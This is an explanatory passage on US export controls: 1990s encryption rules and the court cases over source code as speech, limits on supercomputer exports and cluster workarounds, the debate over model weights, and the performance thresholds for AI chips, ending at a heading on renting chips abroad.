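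Use of the chip was voluntary, and the administration hoped that government purchases and easier export would make it a standard. In 1994 Blaze found a way to make encrypted calls with it that the police could not read. The receiving chip checked the block of data with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random blocks until a false one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. Weak demand was a worse problem, because foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held, and PGP was free. Very few people bought Clipper devices, and the administration moved on to other plans.

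### From munition to ordinary export

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered most commercial encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, as Straight Arrow News recounts in *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). The department's rules, issued at the end of December, allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system that would let the authorities obtain keys much as Clipper had. Posting encryption software on a website still counted as exporting it, unless the owner took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it.

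The new limit matched the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's civilian cipher since 1977. In 1997 volunteers with thousands of ordinary computers took about four months to find one DES key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found one in 56 hours using one machine, which had cost less than $250,000 and was filled with custom chips that only tested DES keys. The group published the machine's software and chip designs in a book because the export rules still exempted printed material.

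That September the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products to most countries without promising key recovery. Banks, insurers and some other foreign customers could buy products with keys of any length. A year later it announced much wider changes, which took effect on 14 January 2000. After one technical review, a company could sell retail encryption products of any key length to customers in nearly every country. Anyone could post publicly available source code without a review if they sent the government a copy or the web address.

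The Sixth Circuit noted in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amended regulations still required a licence for encryption exports to every country except Canada, but the exceptions covered most of what ordinary users and programmers wanted to send. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the notice requirement for published source code that uses standard cryptography.

### A book and a disk

American export rules generally exclude published information. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, software and technology count as published when the public can obtain them without restrictions on passing them on. Similar exclusions cover basic research and teaching. The reasons are both practical and constitutional. A licence requirement does little to keep a foreign government from obtaining information that is widely available in libraries. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*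 compares the exclusion for published information with an exemption for "informational materials" in American sanctions law, and says that both broadly incorporate First Amendment values of free access to information.

According to the Ninth Circuit, the 1996 export rules denied encryption software the exemptions given to other software that was publicly available, came from basic research or was already on sale abroad. Printed source code remained exempt, but the government reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan.

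The engineer Philip Karn exposed this distinction in 1994. In February he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier whose fifth part contains source code for several ciphers. The department replied that the book was outside its control. In March Karn asked about a computer disk containing the same source code, and the department classified the disk as a munition. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times and sued.

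Judge Charles Richey ruled against him in March 1996. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the source code on the disk. He then applied a test from the case of David O'Brien, who burned his draft card in 1966. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, explains that under this test the government may restrict an expressive act if it has the constitutional power to do so, its interest is substantial and unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the restriction on expression is no greater than necessary.

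Richey found that the State Department controlled the disk because it would help foreigners encrypt their messages, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. Karn objected that the same code was already available abroad in the book and on the internet. Richey called this a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which a court should not judge. He also found it rational to treat the disk and the book differently, because Karn conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the rules had changed, without ruling on the constitutional question.

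Daniel Bernstein won a broader ruling. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to show that the rules were absurd. They restricted encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short code that is hard to reverse. Snuffle could turn any such function into an encryption program. The State Department at first told Bernstein that he needed a licence even for his academic paper, but withdrew this demand in 1995, after he had sued.

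In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held, two to one, that the rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until a compiler program has translated it into object code, the form the machine executes. She added that expression is still protected when it is also useful.

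The decision depended as much on the licensing procedure as on the status of source code. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no more specific standard applied. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The government also did not claim that publishing Snuffle would cause direct and immediate harm to the nation, although it had made that claim about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979.

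Judge Myron Bright joined the majority but saw merit in the dissent's view that source code is often not expressive, and he suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case, according to the Internet Library. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The January 2000 rules came out before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the district judge. The case ended in 2003 without a final appeals court ruling.

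Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. Without a licence, he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but not the same chapter in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not decide whether Junger could post his programs. The court said that national security can outweigh the interest in speech and that the record did not show whether it did so here. It returned the case to the lower court to reconsider under the new export rules.

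The *Junger* decision is the firmest precedent of the three, and it lets the government regulate source code if it can show a real harm that the regulation would reduce. Neither appeals court decided whether object code is speech. *Bernstein* explicitly left the question open because Snuffle did not involve object code.

### What the controls delayed

Export controls could not keep strong encryption from a government with its own mathematicians. They had more effect on people who used whatever encryption came with their software. Netscape offered a 128-bit browser in the United States and a 40-bit one abroad, and most foreign users had no reason to look for stronger encryption. The rules delayed these users' access to strong encryption in the main American browsers by about five years.

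To keep selling Lotus Notes, an office program, abroad, its maker gave the NSA part of each encryption key. From 1996 the international edition used 64-bit keys but encrypted 24 of those bits in a form that the NSA could read, so the NSA had to search only 40 bits, while a criminal or foreign spy had to search all 64.

In a 1996 report, the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, concluded that the controls had helped delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but it still recommended relaxing them. The government still keeps secret how much useful intelligence the delay produced, so nobody outside it can properly weigh the benefit against the drawbacks. Richey's point in the *Karn* case was sound but limited. Even if a determined buyer could find the same code elsewhere, the controls reduced the number of convenient products.

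The rules also left some Americans with weaker encryption, because some companies sold the weaker version of a product everywhere rather than maintain two. The effects outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers showed that many web servers still accepted the short export keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

### Why the controls gave way

By 1999 foreign companies were selling strong encryption that American companies could not export. A George Washington University survey that year found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, including at least 167 that used strong ciphers. An Australian programmer gave away a program called Fortify that upgraded the export version of Netscape to 128-bit encryption. The controls were driving some customers to foreign suppliers, whose products the NSA had no chance to review.

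There was little commercial need for strong encryption when the controls began, but the internet had since created one. Online shops and banks needed encryption that a student could not break, and American software companies wanted to sell it worldwide. The National Research Council estimated that the controls cost the American economy at least a few hundred million dollars a year.

Copying made the export controls look foolish but did not end them. PGP reached other countries in 1991, yet restrictions on commercial products lasted another eight years. PGP was free but hard for most people to use, which made it a poor substitute for encryption built into a browser. The controls became untenable when foreign companies could also supply easy-to-use encryption products.

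The courts' contribution is harder to judge. SAN credits an early ruling for Bernstein with pushing Clinton to move encryption to the Commerce Department. But the 1996 rules still required a licence to post source code, which was what Bernstein wanted to do. The Ninth Circuit's decision probably mattered more. The administration announced the wider changes four months later, and the final rules specifically freed published source code. A 1999 lawyers' note, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy*, said that the decision would force the government to rethink its whole approach to encryption if it survived, but that its survival was very uncertain.

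### Are model weights speech?

The same argument has returned over AI model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of some of the most powerful models, but it exempted weights that a developer publishes. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. *The Open Weight Paradox* also claims that courts have consistently given code the strongest protection against prior restraint. The encryption cases do not support this, since the court in *Karn* ruled for the government, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein*, and the court in *Junger* applied a more lenient test.

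*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly serve as instructions for machines. Another Lawfare article takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. It accepts that this is contestable and that governments may still regulate AI systems.

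Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between these two views. It gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone at OpenAI might reject. It is hard to call such an answer a message from one person to another. The article still allows that weights and outputs may have some First Amendment protection.

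Rozenshtein's distinction fits the encryption cases best. Bernstein and Junger succeeded as far as they did because programmers read source code and learn from it. Nobody can read several hundred billion numbers that way, although researchers can work out what some parts of a network do. Weights are closer to object code, but they are even harder to treat as text because no person wrote them, whereas object code is compiled from source that a programmer wrote. The best argument on the other side is that researchers publish weights so that others can test and build on their work, which is one purpose of a scientific paper.

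Under US export law, showing controlled source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, but handing over object code does not, according to a Harvard Law Review essay. Source code's readability therefore gives it more constitutional protection but also subjects it to more export control. Model weights are unreadable, but the essay concludes that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology, because they are in effect the model itself.

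Weights are also harder to replace than source code. If the government had kept every copy of PGP inside the United States, a foreign programmer could still have written something similar from published mathematics. A foreign laboratory without a large supply of AI chips cannot train its own equivalent of a frontier model, even if it understands the method. Withholding the weights can therefore keep the capability from others for a while, and for longer if the government also restricts the chips.

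Printing is not a practical way around a restriction on weights, because the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would fill about 800 million pages at 500 numbers a page. But a developer can put the file online. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

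Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. Such protections could follow *Bernstein*, in which the Ninth Circuit faulted the encryption rules for having no clear criteria, no firm deadline and no appeal to a judge. A licensing law for weights could include all three. These protections would make a refusal slower and easier to challenge, which is a drawback if a model is dangerous. They would also rule out orders like the one in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used a confidential letter to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

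## Export limits on supercomputers

While the United States was restricting encryption software, it also restricted exports of the fastest computers. Weapons laboratories used supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions, and weather services and oil companies bought the same models. These machines differed from office computers mainly in speed, so officials required a licence to export any computer above a set speed.

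For most of the Cold War there were few supercomputers, and almost all of them were American. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) traces how this changed in the 1980s. Personal computers were sold by the million through too many channels to police, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT. Meanwhile, Japanese firms began to compete with American ones in supercomputers. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to jointly control exports of about ten named models, and in 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold.

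### Two ways to rate a computer

The number was composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A manufacturer worked it out from the specifications, without running a program. It took the number of operations each processor could do per second, reduced the figure for operations on short numbers, and combined the processors into one rating for the whole computer. For numbers L bits long, the factor was

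1/3 + L/96.

A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds of an operation. A processor that did 600 million 32-bit operations a second had a rating of 400 MTOPS.

CTP was simple and applied to almost any design, but it left out much of what makes a computer fast in practice. In *Export Controls* (2000), the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), criticised CTP for depending heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignoring how quickly it could fetch data from memory. Specialists who met in 1997 had already found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

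The replacement was adjusted peak performance (APP). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, adopted it in December 2005 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). The United States followed in April 2006. APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. The formula multiplies each processor's peak rate by a weight and adds the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the kind in traditional supercomputers that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The total is expressed in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second after weighting.

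The first American limit under adjusted peak performance (APP) was 0.75 weighted teraflops for countries such as China and Russia. A computer with ordinary processors reached the limit at 2.5 trillion operations a second, and a vector supercomputer at a third of that speed.

### Limits that ordinary machines overtook

The table gives the limits for civilian buyers in China and Russia, with figures from Goodman and colleagues, GAO, and McLoughlin and Fergusson.

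| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Ordinary machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Some graphics workstations were faster by early 1993 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Machines too common to control reached 4,000 to 5,000 by mid-1995 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Forecast to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor computers at 26,000 expected in early 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A popular 32-processor server rated 190,000 |

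The limit rose again in July 1999, February 2000 and January 2001. Altogether it rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. It kept rising after the measure changed to weighted teraflops, from 0.75 to 29 by 2018.

As early as 1991, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete, though the appendix was not part of the main panel's findings. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a maker of graphics workstations, in February 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's products now exceeded it. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, so exporting the faster ones to a civilian customer in China would have required a licence under the 1996 rules.

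Officials followed the market when they raised the limit in August 2000, asking manufacturers what performance mass-market processors would reach within six months and setting the limit just above it. The law required the president to report to Congress on every military use of computers at the new level, but GAO found that his report covered 22 of 172 known uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) judged the next increase inadequately justified as well, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the case for a limit of 190,000 MTOPS focused on how easily buyers could get such computers.

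### A test for a workable limit

The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a study from Goodman and colleagues, who wanted a limit that could be derived from evidence and checked. They started from three premises, all of which must hold: some problems of great importance to national security require a fast computer, some country of concern has the scientists and armed forces to use the results, and fast computers have features that let governments control them.

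If the premises hold, they set a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot control, because it is small, sells in large numbers or comes from many suppliers. If the countries of concern already have something faster, that speed is the lower bound. The upper bound comes from the uses. Each one has a minimum speed below which the answer arrives too late or is too crude to help. With U for the lower bound and m for the smallest of these minimums that lies above U, a workable limit T satisfies

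U ≤ T ≤ m.

If T is below U, the rule covers machines that anyone can get. If T is above m, the rule permits computers good enough for a use the government wanted to prevent. If no important use has a minimum above U, there is no reason to have a limit.

In mid-1995 the study put U at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of research uses began at about 7,000, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore passed the test, and the government chose 7,000. But the study also projected that U would reach about 7,500 within two years and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, and it recommended a review at least once a year.

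The computing power needed for a given problem tends to fall as programmers find better methods, so once ordinary machines exceed it, export limits can never again control that use. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter using a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and by about 2000 mass-market processors were several times faster. The policy could last only if new and more demanding uses kept appearing.

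The estimates were rough. The researchers had about three months, and they found each minimum by asking specialists for the smallest computer that would do the job and looking up its rating. They also paid little attention to networked computers. A follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker. There were many military uses, but it was hard to find one that was very important, that a country of concern would pursue effectively, and that would suffer badly without a computer governments could control.

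### Clusters

A cluster is a set of computers that work as one larger machine through a network and shared software. The export rules rated each computer individually, so a buyer could import many permitted computers and connect them after delivery.

A weather model, for example, splits the atmosphere into small cells and calculates the conditions in each cell from those in its neighbours. If each computer takes a block of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, it calculates a million cells but exchanges only the values on the block's six faces, about 60,000 cells, or 6 per cent. If a thousand times as many computers work on the same atmosphere, each has a block of 10 × 10 × 10 cells and must exchange the values of about 60 per cent of them. Each extra computer therefore helps less, and a slow network becomes the bottleneck.

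Some problems are even easier to divide among computers than weather forecasting. Computers searching for an encryption key hardly need to communicate, which is how volunteers broke the American government's cipher in 1997. Other problems are hard to divide because each step needs the result of the one before, or because the answer must come almost at once, as in some battlefield systems. Buyers still needed a traditional supercomputer with very fast memory for these problems. Industry experts told GAO that the world market for such machines was about 300 a year, few enough to control.

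GAO concluded in December 2000 that the export controls on computers were ineffective. People had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the limit for a single computer was 28,000. GAO published a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the countries the limit was meant to cover.

The comparison is rough, because GAO itself rejected MTOPS as a measure for clusters. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that a commercial cluster performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. If that ratio applies at equal ratings, a 70,000 MTOPS cluster performed like a purpose-built machine rated at about 23,000 MTOPS at most, which was under the limit. But a buyer could make up the difference by adding computers, and connecting them added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. Running a cluster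 took more skill than building one, since staff had to do by hand much of the scheduling that a supercomputer's supplier would have automated. Livermore thought this would matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap.

None of the alternatives GAO collected was clearly better. Officials could have counted empty processor slots when rating a computer, to stop buyers from importing a small machine and filling it later, but this would not have addressed clusters. It was too late to restrict network equipment, because factories around the world already made it. Devices that reported on an exported computer would have worked only if the buyer cooperated, and they could not have shown what the computer was used for.

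### Games consoles

In April 2000, a month after Sony released the PlayStation 2 in Japan, the country's trade ministry put it under export control. The ministry was concerned that a console able to process images so quickly might help guide a missile. According to press reports at the time, anyone taking more than 50,000 yen worth of such goods out of Japan needed a permit. The console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller without a permit could take only one.

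Japan's export rule did little to stop the PlayStation 2 from spreading. Sony launched the console in the United States in October 2000 and eventually sold more than 150 million worldwide. In 2003 a supercomputing centre in Illinois linked about 70 consoles into a cluster for roughly $50,000. No reliable evidence has emerged that anyone used a PlayStation 2 in a missile.

In December 2010 the US Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, presented the Condor Cluster, which combined about 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles with graphics processors and conventional servers. It cost about $2 million and had a peak speed of some 500 trillion operations a second. The laboratory estimated that a comparable supercomputer would cost at least ten times as much. It used the cluster for work such as processing radar images.

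One PlayStation 3 did roughly 20 billion 64-bit operations a second. Its rating under APP, the American measure of the time, was about 0.006 weighted teraflops, less than 1 per cent of the export limit. The consoles in Condor had a combined rating of about 10.6, or 14 times the limit. The consoles were around ten times faster on 32-bit numbers, but APP did not count 32-bit operations.

Condor could not replace every supercomputer, because each console had only 256 megabytes of main memory and an ordinary network connection. The cluster suited problems that split into small, nearly independent pieces. It also depended on Sony letting users install another operating system on the consoles. A software update removed that option in April 2010, so the laboratory had to keep its consoles on the older software.

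### What the limits achieved

The controls worked best while supercomputers were rare. Goodman and colleagues call the Cold War policy effective "beyond reasonable expectations", because there were few known cases of a hostile country secretly obtaining and using a Western machine. Other cases could have gone undetected, but a machine that cost millions and needed its maker's engineers was hard to hide.

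In the 1990s the rules still gave the government grounds to act when it found that a computer had been diverted. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe two cases. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for the nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov without the required licences, and after two years of negotiation it agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. A Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military institute, and the computer was returned to the United States in 1997. Checks on legal exports were less successful. In January 2002 American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 visits in China, some of them to computers that were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

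The limits may have prevented little military progress. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and a convincing simulation of a modern bomb requires secret data from real tests. Faster computers mattered more to countries that already had such data and wanted to improve their weapons with fewer tests. A refusal could also encourage the buyer to build its own machine. After the United States declined to sell the Indian Institute of Science a Cray in the 1980s, India set up a state computing centre. In 1991 the centre completed the PARAM 8000, a supercomputer made of many smaller processors.

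The cost to American industry seems to have been modest by the end. In the 2004 fiscal year, companies applied for licences to send China $35 million worth of computer equipment, technology and software, while total exports of computers and components to China that calendar year came to $780 million. But the limits had been raised over the previous decade, and the figures leave out customers who bought elsewhere to avoid the paperwork.

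### AI training as a cluster problem

AI training is easy to split among many machines. Each machine can calculate the gradient for a different part of the batch, and the results are averaged before the next step. A developer can therefore replace a few fast chips with many slower ones, as cluster builders did in the 1990s.

Machines training a large AI model together have to exchange much more data than machines running a weather model. In the simplest arrangement, each machine sends a number for every weight at every training step. For Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per number, that is 810 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection like the PlayStation 3's would take 1.8 hours, and 200,000 steps would take 41 years for communication alone. Developers therefore pay for far faster links, and methods for training on distant machines are designed to reduce the amount of data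 exchanged.

The export limit applied to much smaller systems than the 2023 American threshold for training runs. In late 2000, five of the newest mass-market processors had a combined rating above the export limit, and a university could assemble such a cluster in a spare room. A training run at the 2023 threshold would occupy about 190,000 gaming cards for 100 days, and the cluster would need its own power supply.

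The supply of parts is also more concentrated now, with a few companies supplying most AI chips and many of the fast links between them. The old limits applied to complete computers, and by 2003 the United States had lifted its export limits on most of the processors inside them for civilian buyers. The newer American limits apply to the chips themselves, so they also cover the parts of a cluster. These limits need a different measure from APP because AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

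Goodman and colleagues' test gives a less favorable result for AI. Uncontrollable hardware is still getting faster, and the minimum compute for a given ability probably falls much faster than it did for weather forecasting or aircraft design. A limit meant to keep others from obtaining a model with that ability has to come down as methods improve, while the spread of ordinary hardware pushes it up.

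## United States export controls on AI chips

Earlier American limits on supercomputers applied to complete machines, and buyers got around them by linking several permitted ones. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict the processors themselves, requiring exporters to get a licence to send China AI chips above a set performance level or much of the equipment used to make them. These controls are the largest attempt so far to slow AI development by withholding a physical input.

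The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the US export controls on AI chips. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the first major revision of these controls, BIS explained that AI models trained on the restricted chips could help China improve its weapons and surveillance systems.

### How long the four properties will last

Sastry and colleagues find that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. Some of these properties will probably last longer than others.

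Computing power should remain excludable because chips are physical objects. A chip can perform only a limited number of operations per second, and capacity that one user takes is unavailable to everyone else. Whoever possesses the chip can cut off a user, if necessary by disconnecting the power. Computing power should also remain quantifiable, because an inspector can count the chips in a data centre and look up their speed.

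How easily AI training can be detected depends on how developers do it. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, before cooling and networking. They accept that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, although nobody has yet demonstrated this with an AI supercomputer. Training spread over many sites would also be harder to find.

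A few companies currently dominate the market for advanced chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and newer, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs. Sastry and colleagues warn that this concentration could change. A government that uses it to deny chips to a large country also gives that country a reason to fund a competitor.

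### The narrow points in the supply chain

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC manufactures them using lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. Shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

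The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. Older machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, can still draw fine lines if a factory exposes the same layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes AI processors for Huawei this way.

AI chips also depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. The stacks sit beside the processor to supply data quickly, because a processor does no useful work while it waits. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how the United States put HBM and more kinds of chipmaking equipment under export control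 in December 2024.

Most of these companies are outside the United States. American law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for some foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. TSMC's factories use American machines, so TSMC cannot lawfully make a controlled chip for a Chinese customer without a licence. The controls on equipment also depend on allies such as Japan and the Netherlands, which added their own restrictions in 2023.

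### What counts as a controlled chip

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its computing performance exceeded a set threshold and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800, and both the A800 and the H800 were legal to export.

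BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed and introduced one based on the size of the chip, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) recounts. The main measure is now total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step contains two operations. The bit length is the length of the numbers that the chip multiplies. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

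The second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern transistors. It stops a manufacturer from avoiding the limit by dividing one large processor into several small ones. A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category if it has

TPP ≥ 4,800, or TPP ≥ 1,600 with a density ≥ 5.92.

BIS also created a category for data-centre chips just below these values. Exporters could send these chips to China after giving BIS 25 days' notice, unless BIS objected.

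After the change, the A800's slower links no longer keep it outside the controls. It does 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, which is over the limit of 4,800. Its area is 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.0, so it would also be in the strictest category on that test.

Companies complained that they had no time to prepare for the 2022 rule. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. But the A800 and H800 stayed on sale for about a year, and Chinese companies bought them in large numbers.

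### A gaming card at the limit

The GeForce RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card in 2023, can do about 661 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,285. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly exempted chips not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", but only if their TPP was below 4,800, so the 4090 was controlled. BIS let exporters send such consumer chips to China on 25 days' notice, but Nvidia stopped selling the card there and made a slower one.

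Nvidia's RTX 4090 D went on sale around the end of 2023. It has 11 per cent fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090 and a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4,707. Nvidia said it was about 5 per cent slower in games.

The table applies the October 2023 tests to six of Nvidia's chips. The values come from the company's specifications and the formulas above.

| Chip | Sold for | TPP | Density | Result for China |
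|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Data centres | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence |
| H800 | Data centres | 15,800 | 19 | Licence |
| H20 | Data centres | 2,368 | 2.9 | Free to export |
| RTX 4090 | Games | 5,285 | 8.7 | Notice or licence |
| RTX 4090 D | Games | 4,707 | 7.7 | Free to export |
| RTX 5090 D | Games | 4,750 | 6.3 | Free to export |

The 4090 D has a density well above 5.92, so the same chip on a card marketed for data centres would need a licence. Its legal status depends on how Nvidia sells it, but buyers may use it differently. In late 2023, Chinese workshops were already removing the processors from RTX 4090s and mounting them on boards that fit into servers.

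Nvidia separated graphics and AI uses more carefully in the RTX 5090 D, released in January 2025. The card has as many graphics cores as the ordinary RTX 5090, but Nvidia reduced its top speed for AI arithmetic by about 29 per cent, which brought it just under the export limit.

Gaming cards are poor substitutes for AI chips in the largest training runs. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100, and lacks a fast link to other cards. It is good enough for running smaller models and for much academic research, so an export limit on chips with this level of performance affects many buyers with no military connection.

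### The Diffusion Rule, the H20 and the H200

Even with controls on exports to China, chips could still reach it through other countries. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences almost worldwide. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), 18 allies could buy without limit, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s, and could get up to twice that by making security commitments to Washington. The rule would also have required export licences for some model weights.

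Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS formally removed the rule in November 2026. The older controls on China stayed in force throughout.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the limits of October 2023. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but its memory is larger and faster. To produce each token, a chip running a language model has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, can produce at most 48 tokens a second for a single user, while an H20, which reads 4,000, can produce at most 57. The H20 is therefore weak for training but good for inference. TPP does not measure memory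 size or speed, and neither did the supercomputer ratings of the 1990s.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the government changed its mind and promised licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from the licensed sales. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20, partly because they suspected that it contained a hidden means of tracking or disabling it.

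President Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is nearly seven times the H20's. In January 2026, a new rule replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse applications for such sales with a case-by-case review, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the level at which the licence requirement begins.

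Under the conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter may send China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese customer must screen its own users, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they have to enter the United States for this check, and they incur a 25 per cent tariff at customs.

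In three years, exports of the H20 went from lawful to restricted and back to lawful, and the government decided that it could sometimes approve exports of a chip that is much faster than the A100, which it had first tried to withhold. Supporters of the new policy say that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. If so, the United States is giving up some of the delay that the controls were meant to cause in exchange for that dependence.

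### Renting chips abroad

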